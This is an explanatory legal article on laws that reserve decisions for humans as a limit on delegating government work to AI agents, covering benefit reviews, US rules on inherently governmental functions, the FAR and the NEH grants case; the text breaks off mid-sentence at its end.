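# Reserving functions for humans by law as a limit on delegation to AI

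## What it means to reserve a function for humans

A reservation is a legal rule that a human, or a human with a stated status, must perform a task or make a decision. For example, only a judge may issue a ruling, only a licensed engineer may stamp certain structural plans, and in the United States only particular public employees may decide whether a household gets food benefits. Most of these rules are older than the AI systems they now affect. The people who drafted them were thinking of other humans, such as contractors who would do a civil servant's work for profit, amateurs who give legal advice, and frauds who practise medicine. Few of the rules mention machines, because no machine could do the work then.

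AI agents can now do much of the work in functions reserved for humans. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools with little supervision. When a person delegates a task to an agent, the agent does it instead of them. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) calls this "a change of owner" and gives the example of a radiologist. A model can halve the time the radiologist spends on a report, but the task still belongs to the radiologist because the model cannot sign the report.

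Suppose a government agency that pays disability benefits uses an AI agent for its periodic reviews of whether recipients are still disabled. In one case, the agent gathers the file, drafts a letter, decides that the benefit should end and sends the letter. The agent is hypothetical, but the US does conduct such reviews, called continuing disability reviews, and in March the Social Security Administration (2026) announced that it would move them from state agencies to a federal unit. The form of the reservation determines whether the law would stop the agent, and at which of the four steps.

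### Three forms of reservation

A performance reservation forbids anyone but the specified human from doing the task. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, has one for the interview with the applicant. According to the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that runs SNAP, the statute allows only state merit system personnel to conduct the interview. These are civil servants whom the state hires and promotes under merit rules. Having a civil servant read the transcript afterwards would not meet the requirement. A law that reserved the whole disability review in this way would bar the agent from doing any part of it.

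A decision reservation lets AI help prepare a decision but requires a person to make the final choice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal institutions, requires this for systems at its two highest impact levels. Under such a rule, the agent could gather information and draft documents, and presumably make a recommendation, but a person would have to decide to end the benefit.

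Under a sign-off reservation, a human must adopt the finished work and answer for it, as an engineer does when stamping plans that someone else may have drawn. Here the agent could reach the conclusion, but an official would have to sign the letter before it went out. This protects little if the official is rubber-stamping, or signing without enough time, information or freedom to refuse. Still, requiring approval just before the letter is sent is sensible. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that irreversible acts, such as sending an external email, need stricter controls on liability than reversible ones, such as drafting it.

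A signature requirement can also remain in force after it stops serving a purpose. Until 1996, a medical or psychological consultant had to sign the US disability form even when the file held no medical evidence, so the consultant was signing for a judgment that no expert could have made. The agency explained the problem in the Federal Register (1996) and dropped the requirement for those cases.

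The agent gets this far with the benefit letter under each kind of rule:

| Rule | Gathers the file | Drafts the letter | Decides to end the benefit | Sends the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance reservation over the whole review | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Decision reservation | Agent | Agent | Human | Agent |
| Sign-off reservation | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, once a human has signed |
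| Disclosure, testing or appeal only | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

People who use AI seem to make similar distinctions unprompted. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how they would want an AI agent to handle everyday tasks such as booking travel or managing money. In about a quarter of the usable written answers, respondents wanted the agent both to carry out work by itself and to support or collaborate with them. One would let it find appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This is modest evidence here, since the respondents were mostly keen AI users thinking about their own errands, and nobody asked them about a state agency deciding their case.

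Humans hold many roles that no law reserves for them. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) groups legal requirements for a human ("hard" constraints, such as the accountant who certifies financial statements) with mere expectations of one ("soft" constraints, such as the clergy member at a ceremony). Only hard constraints reserve a function for humans. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process claims, as Robles reported in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (2026), but this assurance is not a reservation because a later official can drop the policy without repealing anything. The advice to "prioritize human decision making in disability determinations" in the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology and Disability Benefits' *Phase One Report* (2025)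 is not a reservation either. It is a principle for future rules, and an agency can give humans priority without having them decide every case.

### Disclosure, testing and appeal

Many AI rules let the machine carry out all four steps but impose duties on the agency, such as disclosing that it uses the system, testing it for bias, or giving the recipient a person to complain to. With the right to complain, the machine still decides first, and a human looks at the decision only if the recipient objects. This right is therefore not a reservation, though it is the easiest of these duties to mistake for one. If the recipient is too ill to object or misreads the letter, no human looks at the decision.

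In February 2026, Britain stopped reserving most significant decisions for humans and instead gave people a right to contest automated ones. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law that Britain had kept, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Lawyers generally take this as a ban in principle, with exceptions, and it covers decisions on pensions and other statutory benefits, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), the British ban now covers mainly decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. An organisation may automate other significant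 decisions if it informs the person, hears their objections, and lets them contest the result and get a human to intervene.

The remaining ban would seem to cover the letter, because a disability decision uses health data, but there is an exception for decisions that the law authorises on grounds of substantial public interest. Parliament authorised computers to make benefit decisions in the *Social Security Act 1998*, which allows a decision to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The barristers' magazine Counsel points out that this provision presumes human responsibility and long predates language models, so it is not obvious that it would cover an AI agent weighing medical evidence. On its face, the provision is close to the opposite of a reservation, because the officer is responsible for the computer's operation but no human has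 to decide the individual case.

The European Union's AI Act falls somewhere in between. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, notes that the Act classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of them. This oversight applies to the system, and a person can provide it without deciding each case.

### The five parts of a reservation

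Two rules that reserve a function for humans can take the same form but prevent very different things. What a rule prevents depends on the boundary of the task, who qualifies to do it, what assistance the rule permits, how the government enforces it, and what exceptions it allows. The real rule closest to the benefit letter is the Social Security Administration's *Making disability determinations* (1987), a regulation for the state agencies that decide disability claims. SNAP's rules are a useful comparison because, unlike that regulation, they now address software directly.

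The boundary determines which acts the rule covers. The disability regulation reserves the "determination", so gathering records and drafting text fall outside it. SNAP's statute covers the interview and the final decision on eligibility. Guidance can move the boundary without a change in the statute. In January 2010 the Food and Nutrition Service also restricted any task involving contact with clients to merit staff, yet by 2025 it was listing voice agents in Georgia that take changes of address from callers. A boundary can also depend on the outcome. *AllotNet* lets its system queue households for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". A benefits agency that reserved only rejections could leave renewals to the AI agent and would need a person only for the letters that end a benefit.

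A rule that reserves a function for humans may also specify which humans qualify. If it required only "a human", any employee could do the job. The disability regulation normally requires two people, a medical or psychological consultant and a disability examiner, and the examiner must be "qualified to interpret and evaluate medical reports". That section doesn't state that the examiner must be human, because in 1987 nobody needed to specify it.

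Permitted assistance is the help that other people and machines may give the person for whom a function is reserved. The section of the disability regulation that names who makes the determination doesn't limit who or what may draft it. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) describes a Georgia bot that may "prepare, but not certify" some renewals. The bot fills in the household's information and flags mismatches, and a merit worker reviews the case. Staff outside the merit system can also screen applications and follow up on missing documents, according to the agency's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026). The more assistance is permitted, the less the reserved person has left to do. If it extends to a complete draft decision with reasons, that person may only have to read the draft.

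The way a reservation is enforced determines whether anyone notices a breach and who bears the consequences. The Food and Nutrition Service can suspend federal funds to a state, or refuse to reimburse its costs, if the state gives tasks reserved for merit workers to other staff. This gives states a reason to comply, but by itself it doesn't help a household that has already received an incorrect letter. Rookard's *Inherently Human Functions* proposes that US law reserve certain high-impact government decisions for humans and let people sue if a breach directly harms them.

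These reservations have exceptions. A disability examiner may act without the consultant when there is no medical evidence and the claimant refuses an examination without good reason. Another exception, which the regulation set to end in 2018, let examiners act alone on fast-track claims if the result was fully favourable to the claimant. In SNAP, a state needs federal approval before it uses AI. If its plan conflicts with the statute, it also needs a waiver, which is conditional official permission to do something a reservation would otherwise forbid. In May 2026 the Food and Nutrition Service invited states to propose trials in which staff outside the merit system would do the certification work that the statute reserves for merit-system staff.

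Some automation needs no waiver. Texas has a bot that compares death records with its SNAP files and automatically sends a notice of adverse action when it finds a perfect match for someone who lived alone. The Food and Nutrition Service lists this as a change that a state need only report. So even in a programme with a fairly clear reservation, software already sends one kind of letter that takes a benefit away. This is an easy case because there is nothing to weigh, unless the death record is wrong and the person is still alive.

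### From incapacity to law

For a long time, these rules made little practical difference because machines could not do the work they reserved for humans. In 1987, a state agency could not have given a disability review to a computer, whatever the regulation allowed, because no computer could read a medical file and write a reasoned letter about it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe agents, now available for anyone to buy, that can write and run programs, search the web, handle files, control a computer's desktop and work toward one goal for hours. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in January that even its updated set of software and research tasks included relatively few that the newest models could not do. In government, a 2025 proposal from the US DOGE Service would have used AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations and promised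 to save 93% of the working hours. Nobody seems to know what became of the proposal, but according to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the idea of machines generating and justifying regulatory proposals no longer looks far-fetched.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño find that agents can take over only a small share of the world's work outright, and they list four barriers that can keep a task from full delegation. Three of these need not prevent an agency from delegating the benefit letter. The physical barrier does not apply to desk work. The access barrier concerns systems and data an agent would not normally reach, but the agency can give it access to its own files. The trust barrier covers tasks that depend on in-person care or persuasion, and a letter ending a benefit involves neither. The remaining barrier is accountability, which applies where "law, licence or liability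 requires a human to perform or sign".

An AI agent may be able to do a review without doing it well. According to Robles, a member of Congress said in July 2026 that some Veterans Affairs employees report incorrect information from claims-processing technologies. Such errors are a good reason to keep a reservation, but they do not prevent an agency from using an AI agent. If the legislature repealed the rule, a busy agency could use a mediocre system, which it could not have done when there was no system to buy.

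### What reservations are for

When the law is the only barrier to delegating a function to AI, much depends on whether the reasons for the law still hold. Reservations serve several purposes, often at once, and a sound argument against delegating a function to a contractor may not apply to a machine.

The most familiar purpose of reserving a function for humans is competence. In its *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity Fact Sheet*, the anti-hunger group FRAC defends SNAP's merit workers on the ground that the programme's rules are complex and the workers have long training in them. This purpose is the most vulnerable to technical progress, because an agency can test an AI agent against its examiners on old files. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, competence becomes a reason to let it do the work.

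Accountability is a stronger reason to reserve a function for humans. An agency can discipline an examiner, and a court can question one. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that for decisions on fundamental rights, coercion or irreversible harm, legitimacy requires an accountable human in the act of deciding, "regardless of technical capability". Better machines don't weaken this argument, but a signature can be enough to meet the requirement on paper.

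A central worry about contractors was whether they would be loyal to the public. US law bars agencies from outsourcing inherently governmental functions, those so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. Rookard traces that rule to concern about what outsourcing does to the government's independence, accountability and capacity. An AI agent has no shareholders, but its supplier may, and whoever controls the agent's instructions could tilt thousands of benefit decisions at once, where a contractor would have needed the cooperation of many employees. The worry about loyalty therefore still applies, but to the people who supply or control the agent rather than to the agent itself.

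Dignity is a reason to reserve a function for humans regardless of results. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) holds that humans should keep the final say over, or review, decisions that affect a person's liberty or chances in life, and that people should be able to understand and challenge what an algorithm decided about them. *AllotNet* says more simply that the last word should stay with a human whom people can ask "why?" An overworked examiner who sends form letters may not give people much chance to ask this either. But if being judged by a person matters in itself, the machine's accuracy does not remove the reason to reserve the decision for humans.

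Protecting incomes is the purpose that drafters are least inclined to advertise, and the only one that becomes more pressing as AI improves. New York's LOADinG Act shows that lawmakers can pursue it separately from the others. The version signed in December 2024 protected public employees' jobs and barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without "meaningful human review", as Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 402* records. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, the legislature repealed the human-review rule in February 2025, partly restored it that December and repealed it again in February 2026, and the rule never bound any agency. Meanwhile, the job protections expanded from state agencies to schools, universities, counties, cities and villages, although the broadest one, a bar on giving machines future work,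 was dropped early.

The text of the 2026 amendment, published by the New York State Senate, supports the account of the job protections given by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that dislikes the law. Until July 2028, public employers may not use AI if it results in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system. If a county employee in New York now writes the letters that end a benefit, the county may not give that task to an AI agent, because the rule protects the employee's job rather than the person who receives the letter.

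## Inherently governmental functions in United States federal law

New York's job protections restrict moving work to AI, and an older US federal rule similarly stops agencies from moving certain work to contractors. It covers functions that federal law calls inherently governmental, from awarding a contract to setting foreign policy. The rule is broad enough that it could also limit what agencies may delegate to AI agents, but it is uncertain whether it applies to AI at all.

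### An exception to a policy of outsourcing

Circular A-76, a directive from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), commits the government to buying commercial services from private firms. It also sets procedures for comparing the costs of contractors and civil servants. Some work had to be excluded from these comparisons, and early versions of the Circular defined it by contrast with commercial activities. Since 2003 agencies have had to list everything they do and classify each activity as commercial or inherently governmental, according to a December 2014 Congressional Research Service survey, *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*.

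The main legal definition of inherently governmental functions, the work that only federal employees may do, comes from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998, a statute meant to open more work to private firms. The bill was originally called the Freedom from Government Competition Act. Agencies had reportedly been ignoring the Circular, neither holding competitions nor contracting out the work, and Congress passed the Act to try to make them comply. The Act requires agencies to publish yearly lists of their commercial activities, and it defines inherently governmental functions to establish what those lists should leave out.

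The Act's core definition, a function "so intimately related to the public interest" as to require federal employees, is nearly circular, and the useful content is in the elaboration. The term includes functions that require discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government. Judgments about "monetary transactions and entitlements" count. The Act then lists five kinds of function:

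- binding the United States to do something or not to do it, whether by contract, policy, regulation, order or other means
- pursuing the country's economic, territorial or other interests through military or diplomatic action, court cases or the management of contracts
- significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons
- appointing, directing or controlling federal officers and employees
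- exerting ultimate control over federal property, which includes collecting and spending federal money

The definition normally excludes two kinds of work. Contractors may gather information for officials and give them advice, opinions or recommendations. They may also do internal work that is mainly ministerial (requiring no judgment), such as running the mail room, cafeteria or warehouse.

A decision to end someone's disability benefit seems to fall well inside the definition, since it is a judgment about an entitlement and takes money from a private person. Gathering the claimant's file would fall outside it. The definition will matter for continuing disability reviews once the planned federal unit takes them over. An agency that wanted to automate the letter to the claimant probably couldn't rely on the exclusion for ministerial and internal work, because a letter to a member of the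 public is not internal, even if the calculation behind it is purely mechanical.

### The tests in Policy Letter 11-01

By 2008 Congress was worried that agencies were using too many definitions, and it told OMB to produce a single one. In a March 2009 memorandum on government contracting, President Obama warned that the line between governmental and commercial work had blurred. In response, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which is part of OMB, issued Policy Letter 11-01, *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The letter kept the FAIR Act's definition and attached a list of 24 examples. It also added two tests for functions that the definition, the list and other statutes leave unsettled. A function that meets either test is inherently governmental.

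One test, based on the nature of the function, bars contractors from any function that requires exercising the sovereign powers of the United States, however little discretion is involved. The letter's examples are arresting a person, sentencing a convicted person to prison, and officially representing the country in an intergovernmental body. Some commenters on the draft doubted that this would settle much, and the office conceded that the test's value might be limited.

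The other test concerns discretion. A function meets it if exercising discretion commits the government to one course of action when another was open. The function is exempt if existing rules or instructions set a range of acceptable decisions and subject those decisions to meaningful oversight, with an official's final approval where necessary. An agency may therefore let a contractor sell surplus property at prices within a set range.

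An agency could try to stretch this exception by writing very detailed criteria for ending a benefit, having officials audit the results, and arguing that whoever applies the criteria exercises no discretion of the kind the test covers. The argument should fail for disability reviews, because the definition already covers judgments about entitlements and agencies apply the tests only when the definition leaves the matter open. The argument would be stronger for functions that the definition doesn't clearly describe, and more precise criteria would strengthen it further.

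The rule also covers contractors who only give advice. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy bars work so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that it would "effectively preempt" the officials' decision. Officials who approve a contractor's draft must be able to judge it on its merits and consider alternatives. Their approval is only a formality if the government is "completely dependent on the contractor's superior knowledge". The office also tells agencies to consider whether time pressure would restrict an official's power to refuse.

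A few commenters wanted a third test, which would have reserved any function where outside performance created serious risks because the government could not keep enough control over whoever did the work. The office rejected it because it thought the test would cover much the same functions as the other two and would confuse agencies about what contractors could do. The office may well have been right about contractors, but of the three tests, this one best fits the concern that no one may be able to control advanced AI agents.

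### Support work and critical functions

Much of the work contractors do for agencies is close to a reserved function but not reserved itself, such as preparing a budget analysis, drafting a policy document or giving officials legal advice. The letter calls these functions closely associated. Before an agency contracts out such work, it must give special consideration to having its own employees do it. If it chooses a contractor, it must limit the contractor's discretion, arrange oversight in advance and assign enough qualified employees to provide that oversight. It must also deal with conflicts of interest, and label the contractor's people and documents where Congress or the public might mistake them for the government's.

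The letter also created a category of critical functions, which an agency needs to carry out its mission and keep control of it. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must keep enough trained employees to understand its needs, manage the contractor and carry on if the contractor defaults. The office declined to publish a list because what is critical depends on the agency. One example it gave is analyzing burdensome tax rules for the taxpayer advocate at the Internal Revenue Service.

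Applying the same duty to agencies' use of AI might do more than requiring an official's signature. Suppose the disability agency lets an AI agent prepare every review and, over a few years, loses most of the examiners who know how to do one. An official could still sign each decision, and each would look proper on its own. But the agency would no longer have the internal capability that the policy letter requires, and it could not take the work back if the agent failed.

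Roughly 30,350 people and organisations commented on the draft policy letter. About 30,000 of them sent the same form letter, which asked the Office of Federal Procurement Policy to extend the reservation by treating closely associated and critical functions as inherently governmental. The office refused, saying this would keep agencies from using contractors' skills.

### A contract and a regulation, task by task

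The letter advises agencies to classify tasks rather than whole functions, and its examples include the award of a contract. Suppose an agency is buying a records system and treats its AI agent exactly as it would treat a contractor:

| Task | Category | What the AI agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Research the market | Closely associated | All of it, under oversight |
| Decide what the agency needs and approve the contract strategy | Inherently governmental | Nothing |
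| Draft the statement of work | Closely associated | Write the draft |
| Write the technical evaluation of the bids | Closely associated | Write it, if officials can weigh alternatives |
| Draft the memorandum on price negotiations | Closely associated | Write the draft, if officials can weigh alternatives |
| Determine that the price is reasonable | Inherently governmental | Nothing |
| Vote on the source selection board | Inherently governmental | Nothing |
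| Award the contract | Inherently governmental | Nothing |
| Check that the documents are in the contract file | Neither | All of it |

The agent would do nearly all the reading and writing, leaving officials with a few decisions. Someone else may write the technical evaluation only if officials have enough time and knowledge to assess alternative recommendations independently. An evaluation that is proper in a well-staffed office could therefore be improper in one that has lost its experts. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported in October that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. An agency in that position would struggle to provide the required review.

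Federal employees must decide what a regulation contains and how it applies. A contractor may draft the text, analyse the regulation's effects and set out options, provided it follows specific policy direction. If the same rule applied to AI agents, an agent could write a 200-page regulation once an official had settled the policy.

In practice, drafting a regulation is hard to separate from deciding its content, because the drafter makes many small choices about what the rule says. An official might ask for a rule that limits a pollutant and get back a draft that exempts plants below a certain size. If nobody notices the exemption, the drafter has decided part of the regulation.

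Although the letter treats some drafting as support, it allows only federal employees to draft testimony to Congress, replies to congressional letters and responses to auditors. A contractor could therefore draft a regulation that binds millions of people, but not an official's testimony defending it. The rule presumably exists because officials use testimony to account for themselves to their overseers, and the account should be their own.

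### Whether the rule reaches AI

All this assumes that an AI agent counts as a contractor, which seems to depend on who runs the model and what the agency does with its output. Neither the FAIR Act's definition nor the government's list of reserved functions mentions AI.

The prohibition that applies in practice is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for purchasing, which forbids agencies to use contracts to perform inherently governmental functions. An agency that runs a model on its own computers has the best case for being outside this rule, because no contractor is performing the function if the agency's own staff operate the model.

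The FAIR Act defines inherently governmental functions as ones that require federal employees, and the policy letter requires agencies to keep them "reserved exclusively for performance by Federal employees". Software is not an employee, so an agency that lets a model decide claims with no person involved arguably violates that requirement, even if it hired no contractor. But the letter's stated purpose is to guide federal contracting, and an agency could reply that its officials perform the function and use the model as a tool. The agency would probably win, at least where an official has some real part in the decision.

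The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has already provided a mild example of in-house use. In September 2025 it adopted a rewritten part of the FAR that includes the reserved functions. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7* (Koses, 2025), the memorandum to GSA staff, advises people with questions to upload the new text and "Try asking GSAi first", the agency's chatbot, before they email the policy division. Interpreting regulations for officials is on the letter's list of closely associated functions, so a contractor who answered those questions would need special oversight. If the GSA's own staff run the chatbot, the contracting rules arguably impose no requirements.

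When a vendor runs the model, there is a contract, but the FAR's section on reserved functions may not cover it. That section applies to contracts for services, as the law firm Crowell's *FAR Part 7 crosswalk*, a comparison of the old and new texts, shows. A pending rewrite, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), defines a service contract as one that "directly engages the time and effort of a contractor" and whose main purpose is not to supply a product. A contract to decide disability claims for the government would clearly meet this definition, whether the firm used people or AI, but a contract for access to a general-purpose model that federal employees then use to work on claims might not. The policy letter is a little broader because it also counts suppliers of products as contractors.

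Most purchases will be more routine than that. In October 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement was looking for software to help its attorneys manage litigation and investigations (Wilkers, 2026, *ICE wants AI to take on more of its legal workload*). Under the policy letter, government employees must control prosecutions and generally represent the government before tribunals, but sorting documents for their attorneys is support. The GSA has also issued a contract clause for AI purchases. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that people who had commented on the clause were relieved to have it but still worried about how it would work in practice.

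A separate statutory limit applies to evaluating bids. Under the FAR Council's proposed text, an agency generally may not buy advisory services to evaluate proposals for a new contract unless the agency head determines that qualified government personnel are not readily available. This limit might not apply to a vendor's AI that scores bids, because the text exempts routine information technology services unless they are an integral part of a contract for advice. Vendors therefore have an incentive to describe their scoring tools as routine.

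In one respect, the rules would make an AI agent easier to oversee than a contractor's staff. Agencies may not supervise contractors' employees as if they were civil servants, because that gets around the hiring laws. The policy letter therefore warns agencies not to let oversight turn into direct control. A model has no employment status, so this restriction shouldn't stop an official from watching everything it does.

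The easiest way around the reservation is to treat the AI's output as advice, because the FAIR Act normally excludes recommendations from inherently governmental functions. An AI agent could read the file, weigh the evidence and recommend ending the benefit, and the official would adopt the recommendation. The main safeguard is the policy letter's ban on preempting officials' decisions. Officials will find it harder to satisfy as AI improves, because someone reviewing a more capable system's work is likely to depend on its "superior knowledge", which is how the letter describes a rubber stamp. To avoid this, an agency would need better reviewers as it bought better models. Rookard's proposal for a separate category of "inherently human functions" would make it unnecessary to extend a rule about contractors this far.

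### How the rule held up against contractors

The rule has been weak even against contractors. In a 2009 memorandum, President Obama suggested that contractors might already be performing inherently governmental functions because the boundary was unclear. In November 2010 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy singled out for extra management attention professional and technical services, where spending had grown disproportionately. It cited reports by inspectors general, the Commission on Wartime Contracting and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The concern was that agencies were losing control of their own operations.

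The definitions have been a problem throughout. The policy letter was supposed to supply a single definition, but three years later, in 2014, the Congressional Research Service still found two main ones. The FAIR Act and the policy letter used one, and Circular A-76 and the FAR used the other. Their core wording hardly differs, but each elaborates on it differently. Congress has also declared particular work, such as operating the Army Corps of Engineers' hydroelectric plants, inherently governmental without defining the term. Rookard concludes that decades of guidance have often "vexed and frustrated" agencies trying to comply.

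Agencies mostly enforce these limits themselves. Before it seeks bids, an agency must determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental, and OMB may revise that determination. The policy letter gives nobody a right to sue. If a contractor turns out to be doing reserved work, the agency must act promptly, but it may first try closer oversight. It must bring the work back in-house only if that fails, and it may time this to the end of a contract period where possible. It must also find staff to do the work, which is difficult for a shrinking agency.

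The Government Accountability Office and the federal courts have each developed their own tests for identifying inherently governmental functions. But the Congressional Research Service notes that even if a court held that a function was inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the executive branch might still be able to contract it out. The doctrine of inherently governmental functions is separate from the constitutional limits on delegation, and Rookard finds that it did not develop from them.

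Congress has had more effect when it restricted spending. It sometimes forbids agencies to spend funds on contracting out a specific function, which reserves the function without any argument over whether it is inherently governmental. Since 2008 it has also blocked new competitions under Circular A-76, so agencies cannot use them to move civil servants' jobs to contractors. The block would presumably not apply to an agency that replaced employees with software it ran itself, because the agency would not be holding a competition with a private firm.

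### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) to keep only provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The council kept the list of reserved functions. In September 2025 it issued model text for the part of the FAR that contained the list, and the government's tracker, *FAR Overhaul*, lists 23 agencies that have adopted that text. Crowell's comparison of the old and new versions shows mostly changes of wording. For example, "the direct conduct of criminal investigations" became "directly conducting criminal investigations".

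In June 2026, the FAR Council formally proposed moving the list from the part on planning purchases to the part on service contracts, keeping all 20 items. The move makes sense for contractors, but it ties the rule more closely to service contracts, which makes it a worse fit for AI that agencies buy as a product. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reported that the final rules were widely expected to take effect in 2026.

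Little from the policy letter made it into the FAR's 20 items. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy promised to work with the council to align the regulation with the letter, whose list included combat, selecting grant recipients and determining that a price is reasonable. None of these is in the FAR's list, before or after the rewrite. Koses names the letter among the requirements that the 2025 text retains, so it still seems to be in force, leaving agencies to work with two lists.

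The council's proposal would remove some of the surrounding rules. It would delete the FAR's section on Circular A-76, because of the block in Congress, and a section on managing service contracts that the council considered generic. It would keep the duties to assign enough qualified employees to oversee contractors and to mark documents that contractors produce. It would also keep the requirement for a written determination that no reserved work is going to a contractor, but it doesn't say who must provide it. The older text required it from the agency head or a designated official from the office that needs the work.

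## Laws that require a person to make official and judicial decisions

The federal rules on contractors may not cover software that an agency runs itself, so preventing that software from deciding cases would require a more general law. In the United States, that law could be the constitutional limits on who may exercise public power or the duty of agencies to give reasons. The drafters of these laws assumed that a human would make the decisions, so it is hard to tell whether the laws require one. European legislators have addressed automated decisions explicitly since 1978, when France restricted them in its first data protection law.

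### Private power, public office and reasons

US courts limit how far Congress can hand regulatory power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set labour terms for the whole industry, including competitors who disagreed. Four years later it upheld a new scheme in which industry boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, change or reject them. Since then, courts have mainly asked whether the private party remains subordinate to an agency that makes the final decision.

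An agency can retain legal authority over a decision while doing little to make it. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs each quarter, and the estimate takes effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the company only advises and the commission has final authority. An agency that bought decisions from an AI vendor could argue that it, too, had kept the power to reject them. If the agency ran the AI agent itself, challengers might have no private party to object to.

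The Appointments Clause of the Constitution looks more promising as a bar to machine decisions. It requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint every officer of the United States, with Senate confirmation for the most senior. Anyone who holds a continuing post and exercises significant authority is an officer. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges are officers. Agency staff had chosen the judge in Lucia's case, so Lucia got a new hearing before a different judge.

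Software that heard the same cases would exercise the same authority, and nobody can appoint it. That could mean software may never do such work. One could also argue that the Appointments Clause governs people who hold offices, that a program holds none, and that the official who deploys it is the one deciding. No court seems to have settled this. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) offers some support for the second argument. Patent judges were issuing final decisions that no Senate-confirmed official could review, and the Supreme Court's remedy was to let the head of the patent office review them, without requiring review of any particular decision. By that logic, an agency head would need the power to overturn an AI agent's decisions but could let nearly all of them stand.

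The duty to give reasons comes mostly from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Courts set aside arbitrary agency action, and they judge it by the reasons the agency had at the time, not by reasons it adds after someone sues. A language model can write reasons in seconds, but it is harder to ensure that they are the agency's own. The Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", which means the official must consider the evidence, though assistants may sift and summarise it.

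That comes close to requiring a human mind, but it is very hard to enforce. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said nobody should have questioned the secretary of agriculture about how much of the record he had read. Courts still rarely allow such questions without strong evidence of bad faith. If an official adopts an AI agent's decision without reading it, the person affected may have no way to find out.

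Legal scholars disagree about how much of this matters. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing law could accommodate machine learning, even for deciding cases and making some rules. They pointed out that someone has to give an algorithm an explicit goal, which may be more exact than the instructions Congress gives agencies. The worry about the coal producers was that they would favour their own businesses, and an algorithm has no business to favour.

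In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that Congress gives agencies broad powers because agencies are supposed to have expertise and to apply it flexibly. They argue that an agency loses this justification when it passes its judgments to a system it doesn't understand, which implies that it could do so while still satisfying every legal doctrine. They draw on cases such as that of Arkansas, which used an algorithm to allocate home care and cut some disabled people's hours without giving them an explanation they could follow.

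Calo and Citron better explain what goes wrong, but Coglianese and Lehr seem closer to current law, since none of these doctrines clearly forbids a machine decision. The argument that the law can accommodate machine decisions is weakest in assuming an explicit goal. That assumption fits an algorithm trained to predict a defined outcome, but people instruct a chatbot in ordinary words and can leave the most important word undefined.

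### The humanities grants case

That happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds historical, literary and philosophical work. McMahon (2026), a federal trial judge in New York, held in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the government acted unlawfully when it ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in three days of April 2025. Her opinion describes in detail how officials used ChatGPT to choose which grants to end.

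Congress reserved the agency's grant decisions for its Senate-confirmed chairperson, who must normally wait for advice from a council of private citizens before approving or rejecting an application. After an award, the statute allows only limited penalties, which require the chairperson to find that the recipient has failed to do what the grant was for.

In early 2025 NEH staff rated existing grants by how far they involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government before or had any experience with grants. To find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as not applicable, Fox pasted short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all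 to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters.

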